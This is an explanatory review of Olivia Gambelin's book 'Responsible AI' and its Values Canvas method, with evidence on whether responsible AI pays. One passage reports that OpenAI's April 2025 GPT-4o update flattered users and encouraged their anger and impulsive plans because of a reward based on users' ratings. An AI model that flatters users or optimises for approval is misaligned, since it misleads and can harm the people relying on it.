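# Olivia Gambelin's "Responsible AI: Implement an Ethical Approach in Your Organization" (2024)

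## What is the book, and whom is it for?

*Responsible AI: Implement an Ethical Approach in Your Organization* is a 272-page management book by Olivia Gambelin, an American ethicist who advises makers and users of artificial intelligence. Kogan Page, a business publisher, released it in June 2024. The book gives managers a method for choosing a few values, such as privacy or fairness, working out what those values mean in their own company, and building them into training, procedures and technology. Managers plan this work on the Values Canvas, a one-page template that Gambelin designed. Kogan Page's catalogue entry, *Responsible AI*, lists IKEA, Nvidia, Rolls-Royce and NatWest Group among the companies in the case studies.

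### The author and her business

Gambelin began in physics. In the Pondering AI podcast interview *Ethical by Design with Olivia Gambelin*, she recalls that an adviser noticed her taste for theory and suggested a logic course, which led her to philosophy. She took a master's degree in philosophy at Edinburgh in 2019. There she met Anna van Oosterzee, who was studying mind and language, and the two launched a consultancy, Ethical Intelligence. According to the University of Edinburgh's *Philosophy graduates launch tech ethics consultancy*, they assembled fifteen ethics experts and soon had the Scottish Government and the investment firm Franklin Templeton as clients. One early job was a charter on the ethical use of data for a childhood obesity project that involved the Scottish Government and Unicef.

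Kogan Page's publisher biography, *Olivia Gambelin*, names only Gambelin as founder and describes the firm's product as "Ethics-as-a-Service". *Not ‘Can we?,’ but ‘Should we?’*, a profile by Baylor University, where she first studied, describes the firm as turning from large organizations towards start-ups and small companies. By 2024 she was also consulting under her own name, as she explained in AI, Data & Analytics Network's *CEO Olivia Gambelin's Interview About Her Journey and Insights in Responsible AI*.

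Gambelin sells the kind of advice the book gives. Her services page lists keynotes, consulting, workshops and executive dinners, and she has run a conference workshop on the Values Canvas, which anyone can download free. This bears on how far to trust her when she describes what companies need, though it is no argument against the method, and a consultant sees the inside of more companies than most academics ever will. In *Responsible AI strategy with Olivia Gambelin* (Byford and Gambelin, 2024), an episode of Ben Byford's Machine Ethics podcast, she recommended outside consultants for their neutrality, because they are not seeking a promotion or a bigger team. Byford, who runs an AI ethics consultancy himself, agreed. Consultants may be neutral in office politics, but they have a fee to earn and perhaps a contract to renew.

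### Principles without practice

The book addresses a problem that was familiar by the early 2020s. Companies had published lists of AI principles, but the lists were much alike and did not settle what anyone should do in their daily work. Kimberly Nevala, who hosts Pondering AI, estimated that anyone in the field could guess between 75 and 90 percent of a given company's list, and Gambelin agreed. Gambelin describes visiting teams who say they take values seriously and can even name them. When she asks how a value works in action, everyone gives a different answer. Sometimes one colleague has spent six months looking for a solution that another has had for a year.

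Gambelin says her clients kept asking her where to start and what they were missing. She told Byford that she wrote the book so she would have an easy answer for them.

Academic researchers had identified a similar problem. Sadek, Constantinides and colleagues (2024), in *Guidelines for Integrating Value Sensitive Design in Responsible AI Toolkits*, report critics' complaints that ethical frameworks for AI were too abstract, hard to interpret, and little help when two principles conflicted. Researchers and companies had responded with practical toolkits, including card decks, worksheets and software. Sadek and colleagues found 63 of these to consider for their study, but 38 were for technical staff such as developers and data scientists, whereas Gambelin writes for the people who manage such staff.

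A survey by MIT Sloan and the Boston Consulting Group suggests why managers might need the help. Its results appear alongside *1 Reason Why You Shouldn’t Invest in Responsible AI* (Gambelin, 2024), a book extract on the technology site Built In. Of the respondents, 54 percent had difficulty finding experts in responsible AI, 53 percent reported a lack of staff training, and 43 percent said that their senior leaders did not treat the subject as a priority. These are problems of hiring, training and leadership, which a better algorithm would not fix.

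### Responsible AI and AI ethics

Gambelin uses "responsible AI" more broadly than many readers will expect, as an umbrella term for the business practices that make AI work well in an organization. These include governance (the policies and checkpoints that steer decisions), risk management and ethics. By this definition, a firm that spends heavily on a tool that wrecks its staff's workflow has used AI badly, even if nobody outside the firm is harmed.

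AI ethics is the narrower practice of designing and making decisions according to chosen values. Her examples of these values in the Byford and Gambelin interview range from the usual principles of transparency, fairness and privacy to human qualities like empathy and curiosity.

Gambelin says a company can do responsible AI "without ever touching ethics". She thinks every company that uses AI needs responsible AI, but that not every company will take up ethics. She predicts that those that do will gain a competitive edge in the long term, though she gave Byford no figures to support this. Separating the two also helps in her consulting work. When a client gets stuck on a moral dilemma, she turns the conversation to ordinary business practice and gets the foundations in place, so that the company can act on an ethical decision once it has made one.

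Gambelin's definitions are better taken as her own convention than as standard usage. Before publication she said on *Can AI Be Ethical*, a podcast from the investment firm William Blair, that the split was commonly accepted. Byford, by contrast, treats AI ethics as the whole field and suspects that the term "responsible AI" came along because people are allergic to the word "ethics" (Gambelin agreed about the allergy). Sadek and colleagues define responsible AI as work that aligns systems with values like fairness and transparency, so in their sense it always involves ethics. Gambelin has told the AI, Data & Analytics Network that half a dozen names competed until "responsible AI" won out during the boom in generative AI, but people still disagree about what the name covers. A company that announces "responsible AI" in her sense may have promised nothing beyond competent management.

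The two are closer together in the book than in her interviews. In *The Three Pillars of Responsible AI*, another edited extract published by Kogan Page, Gambelin writes that a strategy should reach the root causes of an ethics problem, and that an organization's "foundational values", the few it has selected and defined for itself, must show in its people, processes and technology. Without these values, her advice would still describe a decently run company, but one with no particular aim.

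### Value sensitive design

The idea of building values into a product from the start predates the book, and Gambelin had already written about it for academic readers. Batya Friedman and colleagues at the University of Washington developed value sensitive design in the early 1990s as a method for identifying the values of people affected by a technology and making those values goals of its design.

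The method has three strands, which designers can take in any order and repeat:

- In conceptual investigations they ask which values are at stake, for whom, and where those values might conflict.
- In empirical investigations they find out from the people affected what they in fact care about. These include people who never touch the product but live with its results.
- In technical investigations they examine how the technology itself supports or obstructs the values.

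In *Agile as a Vehicle for Values* (2023), Gambelin and Steven Umbrello, a philosopher of technology at Delft, observed that researchers had written a great deal about how designers could use the method but very little about the managers who decide what designers work on. They proposed fitting the method into Agile, a widespread way of running software projects in short repeated cycles of planning, building and evaluation. The conceptual work starts in planning, technical questions come up during building, and the team learns what people value when it shows them the result.

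Their worked example uses a technique from value sensitive design called "value dams and flows". A dam is a feature or policy that some people strongly oppose, even if they are few. A flow is a value that a large majority would like the system to embody. Suppose a team is building a phone app for families. Most testers like the sense of safety it gives them, but a handful object fiercely to a feature that reports where their children are. A simple vote would keep the feature, whereas dams and flows requires the team to take the objection seriously and look for a design that provides the safety with less tracking or none. Agile teams already collect reactions at the end of each cycle, so the technique requires no new meeting.

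Umbrello and Gambelin therefore added a way to bring value sensitive design into companies through a routine that managers already run. They also hoped it would get Agile teams to think beyond the next deadline. They argue from how well the two methods fit together and report no trial with a working team. Their earlier manual, *A Value Sensitive Design Toolkit for Agile Project Management* (2021), covers the practical steps.

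Some independent evidence suggests that the academic method and the corporate field share their subject matter. In four workshops, Sadek and colleagues had 17 early-career researchers match the values of value sensitive design to the cards of a responsible AI toolkit from Nokia, and the groups found that the two aligned closely. Sixteen of the 17 were students, so the result is weak evidence of how practising managers would see it.

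The book still aims to work through management and existing routines. Value sensitive design relies heavily on asking the people affected what they value, but Gambelin's method starts with the organization selecting its values, which it then tests inside and outside the company.

### Fourteen chapters in three parts

The book's fourteen chapters fall into three numbered parts, according to the contents list in the e-book catalogue entry Perlego's *Responsible AI*.

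Part One (chapters 1 to 5) covers values and why they are worth the effort. Gambelin first defines ethics in AI, then explains how an organization finds and defines its own values. Chapter 3 covers what she calls the duality of ethics, its use both for managing risk and for prompting innovation, and chapter 4 ties the values to the organization's objectives. Chapter 5 is unusual for a book of this kind, since its title refers to five reasons against investing in responsible AI and only one in favour. One of the reasons against is time. Citing research by MIT and the Boston Consulting Group, Gambelin warns that a company may wait about three years for any effect on its business, and that anyone who wants quick results may be better off investing elsewhere. Her reason in favour is that people who do this work come to understand what they are building so thoroughly that they can be proud of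 it.

Part Two (chapters 6 to 9) presents the book's tool. Chapter 6 introduces it as the remedy for a "blindspot", and the other three chapters cover one pillar each: People (who is building the AI), Process (how they are building it) and Technology (what they are building into it).

Part Three, chapters 10 to 14, is about getting an organization to change. Readers place their company in one of several phases of adoption and then build a strategy. Chapter 12 is about who is responsible for responsible AI. As Gambelin recalled to Byford, the closing chapters go through the main business functions, so that someone in public relations finds a different role from a product manager or a technical executive. Where a company has no ethics team, she mostly sees the strategy assigned to whoever already runs the AI strategy, often a chief AI officer or chief technology officer. Chapter 13 covers the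 responsible AI professional. Gambelin (2020) had tried to define this role early in her career in *Brave*, a preliminary account of what an AI ethicist is and does. The last chapter, "In Pursuit of Good Tech", shares its name with her newsletter.

### The intended reader

When asked whom the book is for, Gambelin first named business leaders who are adopting or developing AI. She pictures someone who feels obliged to do something about AI and is "excited and slightly scared". Her second audience is specialists in responsible AI, her own field, who she hopes will find a well-organized version of what they already know.

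Gambelin does not write for people with bad intentions, and told Byford that catching them is a job for regulators and non-profit organizations. She also does not do compliance work, so readers who mainly want to know what the law requires will need another book. The book is also for companies that buy AI rather than build it. Gambelin holds firms to the same standard for both kinds of system because, in her view, a firm that uses a badly designed system will have to answer for the consequences.

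Both Kogan Page and Gambelin present the book as suitable for organizations of any size. Small firms, she argues, can change quickly, since it is far easier to train 20 employees than 2,000 or 20,000. But they can seldom afford an ethics team and may struggle to pay for an experienced consultant, so she recommends education and measures that serve several purposes, such as a quarterly workshop that trains staff and gets them talking about what they have tried. Large firms tend to use formal frameworks run on governance software, and can afford a separate measure for each need. Because a value can get lost in more places in a large firm, she advises writing a general definition of it for the whole company and then adapting that definition for each business unit and product.

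Gambelin draws all this from her consulting and cites no comparative data for it, though her experience ranges from young start-ups to some of the largest banks. Small firms probably have the most to gain from the book, since for the price of a paperback they get a method that they could not easily hire someone to introduce. They will have to do more to adapt it, though, because the four companies that the publisher highlights from the case studies are all very large.

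## Why does Gambelin treat ethics as design and strategy instead of compliance?

Compliance means meeting the requirements of laws, standards and internal rules, and being able to show it. Gambelin regards it as the minimum. She told William Blair that lawmakers regulate an issue once people have found a concrete answer to it, so the law covers what a company absolutely must do. She thinks ethics starts with what a company should do, which is often still a grey area. The people who design products and set strategy work in that grey area, so she addresses them and leaves compliance to specialists.

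Her argument rests on four premises:

1. Most ethical failures of AI begin in people and procedures, and few begin in the architecture of a model.
2. Values can therefore direct decisions long before anyone has a finished product to check.
3. A value can suggest new products as well as rule some out.
4. Companies that work this way earn trust, and with it a lasting commercial advantage.

The last of these matters most to managers who have to justify the expense, and it is also the hardest to prove.

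### Where AI failures begin

Gambelin told Pondering AI that "9 times out of 10" the challenges companies face with AI are human ones. In the book extract that Kogan Page published, she traces most ethical problems to poor management of people and poor operational processes. A company that goes straight to technical fixes may see a few good results, but it may also waste money because nobody knows how to apply the fixes or has a procedure for repeating them.

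Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the relationship between human-centric AI and firm idiosyncratic risks*, recount how the Commonwealth Bank of Australia tried to cut 45 jobs in July 2025 because it was bringing in an AI voice bot. A month later it reversed the decision and admitted that it had not fully considered how the cuts would affect the business. By then, customers were less satisfied and costs had risen. The case fits Gambelin's approach because the bank's mistake was in its planning, which is management work.

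Other failures start in the engineering. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and encouraged their anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI withdrew it within days. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company blamed changes in training, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. A staff workshop on values would have been unlikely to reveal that problem. A test for flattery might have caught it, but OpenAI's launch checks didn't include one. Part of this case could still support Gambelin's argument, since some testers had said that the model felt slightly off and the company launched it anyway.

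Most failures probably have mixed causes like these, which makes "9 times out of 10" impossible to check. In MIT Sloan Management Review's *Mature RAI Programs Can Help Minimize AI System Failures*, eBay's chief AI officer, Nitzan Mekel-Bobrov, explains that an AI system often combines so many components that nobody can tell exactly where or why it failed. Gambelin's figure is her impression as a consultant, and companies that hire a strategy consultant are likely to have strategy problems.

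The premise could also do harm if managers took it as permission to put off technical work. In 2025, Boston Consulting Group (BCG) and MIT Sloan Management Review surveyed 1,221 people and found that many companies were rushing out policies and training while their testing was underdeveloped or missing. BCG sells testing tools, so it has an interest in this finding. Gambelin makes technology one of her three pillars, but she turns to it last.

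### Values before there is a product

Gambelin calls her alternative ethics-by-design, which uses values to shape a product from the start instead of checking the finished product against rules. She puts values on the same level as business objectives, since both define what a team is aiming for. On Pondering AI, Kimberly Nevala gave a reason for this from her experience of data governance, where nobody has managed to write a list of dos and don'ts that covers every situation. Values can still guide a team in situations the list doesn't cover, but someone has to make a judgement and take responsibility for it. Gambelin sees companies so afraid of getting this wrong that they never start.

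This premise depends less on the previous one than her "therefore" implies. The OpenAI failure was largely technical, but values can guide technical decisions too. Long before launch, engineers chose to reward answers that users liked, which was also a judgement about what makes an answer good.

Buyers of AI are in a weaker position because another company has made most of the design decisions before the buyer's values come into play. In a survey that BCG (2023) ran with MIT Sloan Management Review, 53 percent of organizations used only AI tools made by others, and such tools accounted for 55 percent of all reported AI failures. Buyers can still refuse a product. Gambelin describes a company that rejected an otherwise ideal supplier when the supplier would not disclose its responsible AI policy.

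Since generative AI arrived, Gambelin's clients have mostly asked her how to use AI products. She told her and Byford's listeners that design work is useless if designers ignore how people will use the result.

### The risk and innovation approaches

A company can use a value such as privacy in two ways. In the risk approach, it tries to prevent violations of the value, so the team asks how personal data might leak and how to stop it. In the innovation approach, it designs a product to advance the value, so the team might ask what privacy could mean to its users beyond what existing products offer.

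Gambelin's best example, which she gave to Pondering AI, is a banking app. Suppose the bank values human agency, meaning that people should control their own money and information. The risk approach leads the team to restrict where information can go within the app and how the bank shares it. Gambelin considers this important, but it produces only restrictions. If the team instead asks how the app could help users take control of their finances, it may come up with a feature that nudges them towards better habits, on terms they set. Users could discuss their financial health with it as they would with an adviser, and their data would stay within their own system.

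The two approaches depend on each other here. A guidance feature has to draw on a lot of personal data, so without the restrictions it would threaten the control it is supposed to provide. The example also leaves open whether the user really sets the terms. This matters a lot because a bank profits when customers take out its loans, and a nudge towards a loan can look much like a nudge towards good habits.

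Gambelin does not reject compliance or risk work, and she encourages companies to start with risk, which she compares to plugging the holes in a water tank before filling it. A team that thinks only about innovation will probably miss a regulation and keep wondering whether it should be doing the work at all. Once the safeguards are in place, it can design more freely. Gambelin told her and Byford's audience that a mature company works on both risk and innovation, and that the book includes a framework for deciding which deserves more time and money for each value. Companies in finance, health and media usually come to her worried about risk, while those in creative or lightly regulated fields are more likely to ask how a value could set them apart.

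Whether values generate products can partly be tested with data. In *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Attention and Firm Innovation*, Xiong, Xu and colleagues (2025) analysed 2,452 earnings calls, in which executives discuss results with investors, from S&P 500 companies between 2011 and 2021. They used a dictionary of 480 terms to detect talk of responsible AI, then counted each company's patents in the following year. Companies whose executives talked more about responsible AI obtained more patents, and other inventors cited those patents more. This held when the researchers controlled for how much executives talked about AI in general. It also held for both patents that broke new ground and patents that refined existing technology, which counts against the idea that ethics yields only minor adjustments.

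The results differed by value. Attention to autonomy, the value in the banking example, was associated with more patents, as was attention to explaining AI decisions and, less strongly, to avoiding harm. Attention to fairness was associated with fewer patents, though this result was only weakly significant. Xiong and colleagues suggest that audits and reviews may take engineers away from new work. A company that chooses fairness should perhaps not expect it to produce inventions, but that is no reason to drop it, since patent counts don't measure how many applicants a fairer system stopped rejecting.

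### Does it pay?

Gambelin says that companies that accept accountability for their AI win users' trust, and that this is creating a loyal customer base. She told William Blair that research by MIT and BCG found that responsible AI practices reduce the failure rate of AI by 28 percent, which she called huge because the rate is otherwise between 86 and 93 percent.

Her figure closely matches one in *Responsible AI Is About More Than Avoiding Risk*, an article by Mills, Singer and colleagues on a BCG and MIT Sloan Management Review survey of more than 1,000 executives. In the survey, companies that expanded their responsible AI programme ahead of their AI capabilities had nearly 30 percent fewer AI failures. These failures were incidents such as technical glitches, biased decisions and breaches of privacy, and only about a quarter of respondents reported any. But Gambelin combines her figure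 with a failure rate of around 90 percent, which must refer to something else, most likely projects that never deliver what the company wanted.

The survey also cannot show that the programmes caused the improvement. A well-run company with money to spare is likely to have both a responsible AI programme and fewer failures. Half of the companies with the most advanced programmes said the work had led to better products and services, compared with 19 percent of the others. These figures come from executives judging their own programmes, and the firm that conducted the survey sells advice on running them.

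Independent researchers have looked for the same link with better data. Xiong and colleagues did more than most to rule out other explanations, accounting for each company's existing culture of innovation and reweighting their sample to compare similar companies. The link to patents remained, and they conclude that their checks support a causal interpretation. However, they mainly compared companies within an industry rather than the same company before and after its executives took up the subject, so lasting differences between companies could still explain some of the pattern. They recommend natural experiments as a next step. A link to patents also doesn't establish a link to profits. The University of Westminster's *Westminster research finds that companies prioritising ethics in AI are more productive* (2026) presented the study as a finding about productivity, which the researchers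 did not measure.

Liu and colleagues studied 16,461 yearly observations of listed companies in China from 2015 to 2023. They searched the companies' patents for "human-centric" AI, meaning AI designed to assist people instead of replacing them and to respect ethical limits. Companies with such patents had steadier share prices, after the researchers adjusted for market-wide movements. Investors may be rewarding careful design, as the researchers believe, or careful companies may be steadier in general. The link was weaker where the chief executive had a background in information technology, which surprised the researchers.

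The most direct evidence on trust comes from research with 3,268 consumers. According to Harvard Business Review's *How responsible AI protects the bottom line* (2025), it found that features such as privacy and auditability could raise a product's adoption by up to 63 percent. That is the best case, and it excludes the cost of building the features. The whole literature is weak on costs. *Measuring Firm-Level AI Ethical Awareness* (2026), a conference paper on American companies, starts from the observation that nobody yet knows whether the strategic benefits justify the expense.

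Researchers also don't agree on how to identify companies that do this work properly. The World Economic Forum's *Businesses aren't prioritizing AI governance. Here's why that holds them back* (2026) puts the share of organizations with responsible AI fully in operation at under 1 percent, whereas a quarter of companies in BCG's 2025 survey had fully mature programmes.

A manager can reasonably conclude that responsible AI is compatible with commercial success and may contribute to it. Gambelin goes further and claims a *lasting* advantage. This claim would have a problem even with better data, because an advantage lasts only until competitors copy it, and she agrees that most companies already choose nearly the same values.

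### Bad values and manipulation

Ben Byford raised a different kind of objection in his interview with Gambelin. He asked what happens when a company builds its whole strategy on values that are bad for society. Gambelin accepted that this can happen, but said it is far less likely when a company deliberately selects its values, defines them, and tests them inside and outside the organization. She thinks the greater danger is a company that assumes its people are good and never asks what drives them.

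Testing is a fair answer to carelessness, since it can expose a value that customers find useless or offensive. It is weaker against a value that suits the company and its customers but harms someone else. Gambelin described a poor choice as one that was not "strategically the right" value for the company, its market or society, but the interests of these three can conflict. A lender that prizes speed may please its shareholders and most of its borrowers while wrongly turning down a minority of applicants. Testing may not catch this unless someone asks the rejected applicants.

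Byford then asked whether companies could use Gambelin's techniques to manipulate people. He argued that user experience design began as a way to build products around people's needs, and that companies have since used its techniques to exploit them. Gambelin agreed that the same could happen with hers. She left such companies to regulators and non-profit organizations, but also predicted that manipulative design works for a while before people tire of it. Her example was Facebook, which was designed to keep people looking at the screen and which, she said, no one in the youngest generations uses any more.

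She is partly right about young people. The Pew Research Center found that 32 percent of American teenagers used Facebook in 2024, down from 71 percent a decade earlier. But 61 percent used Instagram, which Meta also owns. Facebook as a whole has not collapsed either. In December 2023, 2.11 billion people used it each day, 6 percent more than a year before. Meta has since reported only a combined figure for its apps, which reached 3.58 billion people a day in December 2025. If Facebook's design was manipulative, it has benefited the company for two decades.

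Gambelin gave William Blair a more convincing account of social media, and it points the other way. Facebook's Like button had harmful effects, she said, but the company had no means of feeding research on them back into the design, and by now the feature is too ingrained to remove. When Instagram tests hiding the number of likes, people use the app less. On this account harmful design can last precisely because it works, and a company needs to catch it early. (She also said that suicide rates had doubled or tripled in the year after the button appeared. Nothing of the kind happened in the United States, where the rate rose by a few percent.)

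### What the law has already settled

If catching bad actors is the regulators' job, much depends on what regulators can do. The main example is the European Union's AI Act, which also binds companies elsewhere if they supply AI to the European market. Since February 2025 the Act has banned AI that uses purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. Companies must follow this ban whatever their own values are. But the threshold is high, and an app that only takes up its users' evenings would probably not meet it. The Act therefore leaves much attention-grabbing design to other laws and to companies' own values.

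The Act permits AI in sensitive fields such as health, finance and employment, but sets rules on testing, documentation and human oversight. A bank that uses AI to judge customers' creditworthiness must follow these rules whatever values it has chosen, so it cannot put speed ahead of oversight. It would have more freedom with a feature that only comments on a customer's spending. The Act introduces its duties in stages, so a company also has to check which already apply.

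Makers of general-purpose models, which many other products run on, face closer supervision. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their sale, and fine their makers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*, August 2026).

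Gambelin welcomes the Act for bringing standards to what she calls a Wild West, but she recognizes that law moves slowly. The Act's first draft did not mention generative AI, she told William Blair, and the release of ChatGPT sent lawmakers back to work on it. Companies need another guide in the meantime, which supports her case for values. Her idea that law records answers once people have found them is less convincing. Legislators also settle questions people still disagree on, such as how much risk a company may impose on others, because otherwise the company would decide alone.

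In BCG's 2025 survey, 87 percent of respondents said internal bodies were the main ones holding their organization accountable for its use of AI, and only 7.5 percent named outside regulators.

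## How does the Values Canvas turn a value into company practice?

A value such as privacy can guide staff only if they know what it means for the decision in front of them. Gambelin's method therefore starts with a written definition, though she has a low opinion of most companies' definitions. On the Pondering AI podcast, she gave the example "we don't steal your data", which she estimated covers perhaps 5 percent of the cases a team will face. If a company would gladly shout its definition from a rooftop, she suspects it is a slogan. A definition needs enough depth to give people some help in each of the different situations where they refer to it.

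### Living and layered definitions

Gambelin wants definitions to be living, meaning that the company revises them with experience, for example when it meets a case the wording does not cover or finds that following the wording has bad effects. She also wants them layered, with a root definition for the whole company and narrower versions for each business unit and product.

Gambelin gives no finished example, but privacy at an imaginary retailer shows how the layers might work. The company defines privacy as collecting only the personal data it needs for a service the customer has asked for. Its sales staff need to know whether they may use a customer's past purchases to decide whom to call. Its engineers need to know how long to keep records and who may open them. The shopping chatbot's team has a narrower problem, because customers sometimes volunteer details of an illness or a divorce.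 It might decide to delete these when the conversation ends. If the retailer later wants to train a model on old conversations, the root definition doesn't make clear whether it may, so someone has to revise the definition.

Kimberly Nevala suggested a comparison with case law, in which past cases show how courts have interpreted a statute. A record of earlier decisions would suit a living definition because staff could see why the wording had changed. It would also guard against teams that find the privacy rule inconvenient and present their exceptions as lessons from experience, since a few such exceptions can remove most of the rule. Gambelin's requirement that every local version point back to the root definition helps prevent this, but only if someone outside the team has to approve the changes.

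### Three pillars and nine elements

Once a company has defined its values, it uses the Values Canvas to plan how to apply them. Gambelin modelled the canvas on the Business Model Canvas, a one-page template on which entrepreneurs map nine areas of a new company to see what they have and what they lack. Hers also has nine parts, which she calls elements, with three in each of the three pillars. Each element is a need that the company must meet to put its values into practice. The chapter titles mostly refer to building AI, but the pillars' questions on Gambelin's download page, *Values Canvas*, also cover companies that only use it.

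| Pillar | Question | What the company needs |
|---|---|---|
| People | Who is building or using the AI? | Staff who understand the values (educate), have reasons to apply them (motivate) and talk about their work (communicate) |
| Process | How are they building or using it? | Workflows, policies and checkpoints that lead staff to decide by the values |
| Technology | What AI are they building or using? | Data and AI practices that match the values, current techniques and suitable tools |

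Motivation is the easiest of the three People elements for a company to skip. Gambelin points out that busy staff will ignore a cumbersome framework unless they have a reason to use it, so she recommends changing their performance targets to reflect the company's values.

The Process pillar covers most of what companies call AI governance. Gambelin's main advice here is to study how a company already makes decisions before adding anything. If managers impose a rigid procedure on teams that are used to deciding for themselves, she expects that it will cause friction and that the teams will then abandon it. Sometimes an extra step in an existing tool is enough. This advice is sensible, though it can conflict with the purpose of a checkpoint, which is sometimes to stop a team from doing what it would otherwise do.

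The Technology pillar comes last because it relies on the People and Process pillars. In the extract Kogan Page published, Gambelin says People builds the skills, Process builds the mechanisms, and Technology builds the AI itself.

### The fairness workshop

Gambelin's best illustration of the People pillar is a quarterly workshop on fairness that meets all three of the pillar's needs. It educates staff about what fairness means in their company. The company motivates them by rewarding those who find new ways to reduce bias. Staff spend half of the session sharing what they have been working on, which gets them communicating.

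The training has to be specific to be useful. A lender, for example, could aim to approve the same share of applicants from different groups, or to wrongly reject the same share of creditworthy applicants from each. A change that helps with one goal can make the other worse. Without an agreed definition of fairness, two engineers could attend the same workshop and then adjust the same model in conflicting ways.

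The reward needs care too. Someone rewarded for the best idea of the afternoon may return to a job where her manager judges her only on how fast she finishes features. Changing her targets would do more than the reward, as Gambelin's advice on motivation implies.

Suppose someone at the workshop proposes testing the loan model for wrongful rejections in each group. Acting on the proposal takes work outside the People pillar. Under Process, the lender needs a checkpoint before launch where someone with the power to delay it reviews the results. Under Technology, it needs software to run the test and suitable data, including some way to estimate which rejected applicants would have repaid. That estimate is hard to make because the lender never sees how those applicants would have handled the loan. The workshop takes fewer resources than the other parts, and fairness becomes company practice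 only when all of them are in place.

### Finding the gaps

A manager fills in the canvas by writing down what the company already does about each element. At the lender, the People boxes might contain the workshop and its prize, while the boxes for checkpoints and testing tools stay blank. Gambelin says a company that finds it is missing about half the canvas knows where to direct next quarter's budget. It can also see which strengths to rely on.

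This helps someone who does not know where to begin, but a full box shows only that an activity exists. An annual training video that staff barely watch would fill the same box as a good workshop. Managers would also need to ask what changed as a result of each element, and they would need evidence to answer that.

The layout also gives every element the same space, and in the extract Gambelin recommends drawing on all three pillars without preferring any. This is a fair warning against neglect, but it could mislead a company deciding what to spend on, because some gaps can do more harm than others. The lender in this example should probably pay for the test before it improves internal communication, even if both boxes are empty. Gambelin's framework for weighing risk against innovation offers a way to set priorities among values, but a company must still decide which gap to close first.

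### Who owns the strategy

Gambelin assigns the strategy to the technical executive who already runs AI because she considers a company's AI strategy and its responsible AI strategy to be the same thing. She described the work to Byford and Gambelin's listeners as change management because it has to involve the entire business.

A senior owner has the budget and authority that a lone ethicist often lacks. But the role also creates a conflict of interest, because the executive who has promised the board a launch date will also decide whether a worrying test result is reason to miss it. Byford wondered whether quality assurance staff could keep the measurements that show whether a company has done the work. Gambelin agreed that they have a role but left ownership with the technical heads. His suggestion deserves more weight than that, since quality assurance staff already look for faults in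 other people's work. A company could leave the strategy with its chief AI officer and have someone who does not report to that officer judge the results.

How much of this a company needs depends on how far along it is. The book has readers identify their phase of adoption before they build a strategy. This makes sense because a company with no policy has different problems from one with an unused policy. Many readers will be near the beginning. Gambelin told Byford that in 2020 she assumed every company was using AI, and that she learned from the later rush to adopt generative AI that hardly any had been.

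### The company examples

The publisher names IKEA, Nvidia, Rolls-Royce and NatWest as case studies but does not explain what each one illustrates. Rolls-Royce and IKEA have publicly described their approaches, and their accounts give some idea of how a large company puts values into practice.

Rolls-Royce's *The Aletheia Framework* explains that the company uses its own toolkit for ethical and trustworthy AI in its business and gives it away to anyone who wants it. The company's FAQ describes the toolkit as one part of a "Digital Product Integrity Passport", a set of checks within its management system. Rolls-Royce was extending these checks to AI for managing its supply chain and designing products, and to the Intelligent Borescope, a product for inspecting engines. In Gambelin's terms, including the toolkit in these checks is a Process measure, and it is well placed because staff meet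 the ethical questions in a procedure they have to complete anyway.

Rolls-Royce also acknowledges that its toolkit assumes good intentions and some awareness of safety, and it warns that a superficial assessment will bring little value. These conditions are easier to meet at Rolls-Royce than at most firms. UNSW BusinessThink's *Rolls-Royce's Aletheia Framework* notes that an error in making jet engines can endanger lives and that regulators demand exceptional reliability. People who build engines are used to stopping for an inspection, a habit that a marketing agency would not acquire by adopting the same form.

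IKEA is more complicated because the name covers several companies. Inter IKEA Group, which owns the brand, describes its approach to AI as "values-led decision-making". Umeå University's *Values-led decision-making in the age of AI* describes a lecture on this approach by Giovanni Leoni, who works on digital ethics at the group. The values come from the company's existing culture. Inter IKEA Group's *Ethics and Integrity* states the vision as "a better everyday life for the many people". By Gambelin's rooftop test, this is a proclamation, and an engineer could not use it to decide how long to keep a customer's data.

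Ingka Group, a separate company and IKEA's strategic partner, has come closer to a usable statement about data. DataEthics.eu's *IKEA Gives Users Big Promises on Privacy and Data Ethics* reports that Ingka published a Customer Data Promise and then began to redesign IKEA's digital services around data ethics. Unlike an internal definition, a promise to customers is something outsiders can hold the company to.

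These examples are good evidence that the practices exist. Showing that they worked would take evidence such as faults the checks caught, launches they delayed, or fewer customer complaints than at a similar company. The examples also don't show what the canvas can do. Rolls-Royce (2021) was already presenting its toolkit as a new global standard three years before Gambelin's book came out, so the canvas cannot have produced it. There is no public sign that any of the four companies used the canvas to plan its work.

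Gambelin has since published further examples. The index of her newsletter, *In Pursuit of Good Tech* (2025), includes a "Values Canvas Case Study" from August 2024 on seeking domain feedback for AI alignment. A practice can illustrate one of the canvas's elements even if the company never filled in the canvas, so the label alone does not show that a company did.

### What happened with a similar canvas

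The nearest thing to a test of the Values Canvas is a study of a different template, the Data Ethics Canvas, which the Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, published in 2017. Like Gambelin's canvas, it is free and fits on one page, but it is for individual projects and consists of questions in 15 bubbles. People downloaded it 3,525 times in 2024. For *Brokering Ethics*, Worth, Panagiotidou and Simperl (2025) interviewed 22 people who had used the current version, which dates from June 2021. In interviews of 30 minutes to an hour, they asked how people had used the canvas and what they thought had come of it.

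The users liked the format. One said a "playbook" put them off because it sounded like a lot of reading, whereas a single page was easy to start on. Some valued being able to point to a document from a respected institution when colleagues asked why they were raising awkward questions. One described technical staff who had no interest in ethics until a session with the canvas, when they saw that they should think about it when analysing and presenting data.

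The effects of the sessions were much less certain. Two users said the canvas had helped to stop a project that was too risky, and five said it had let a project go ahead by showing how to deal with people's concerns. But the people who ran workshops often did not know whether anyone had acted on them, and none of the organizations had formally evaluated the effect. One user said the canvas identifies a possible harm but "doesn't link to the enforcement work". Good results depended heavily on a skilled facilitator or a determined insider, who often rewrote the questions to suit the organization. Most sessions included only the organization's own staff, so the people its data affected had little chance to object.

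These interviews probably make the canvas look better than it is. Seven of the 22 interviewees worked for the Open Data Institute, and most of the rest were champions of the tool. Two of the three researchers also worked at the institute part-time. The researchers acknowledge that interviewees who trusted the institute may have held back some criticism. The doubts about follow-up are more convincing because they came from people inclined to like the tool.

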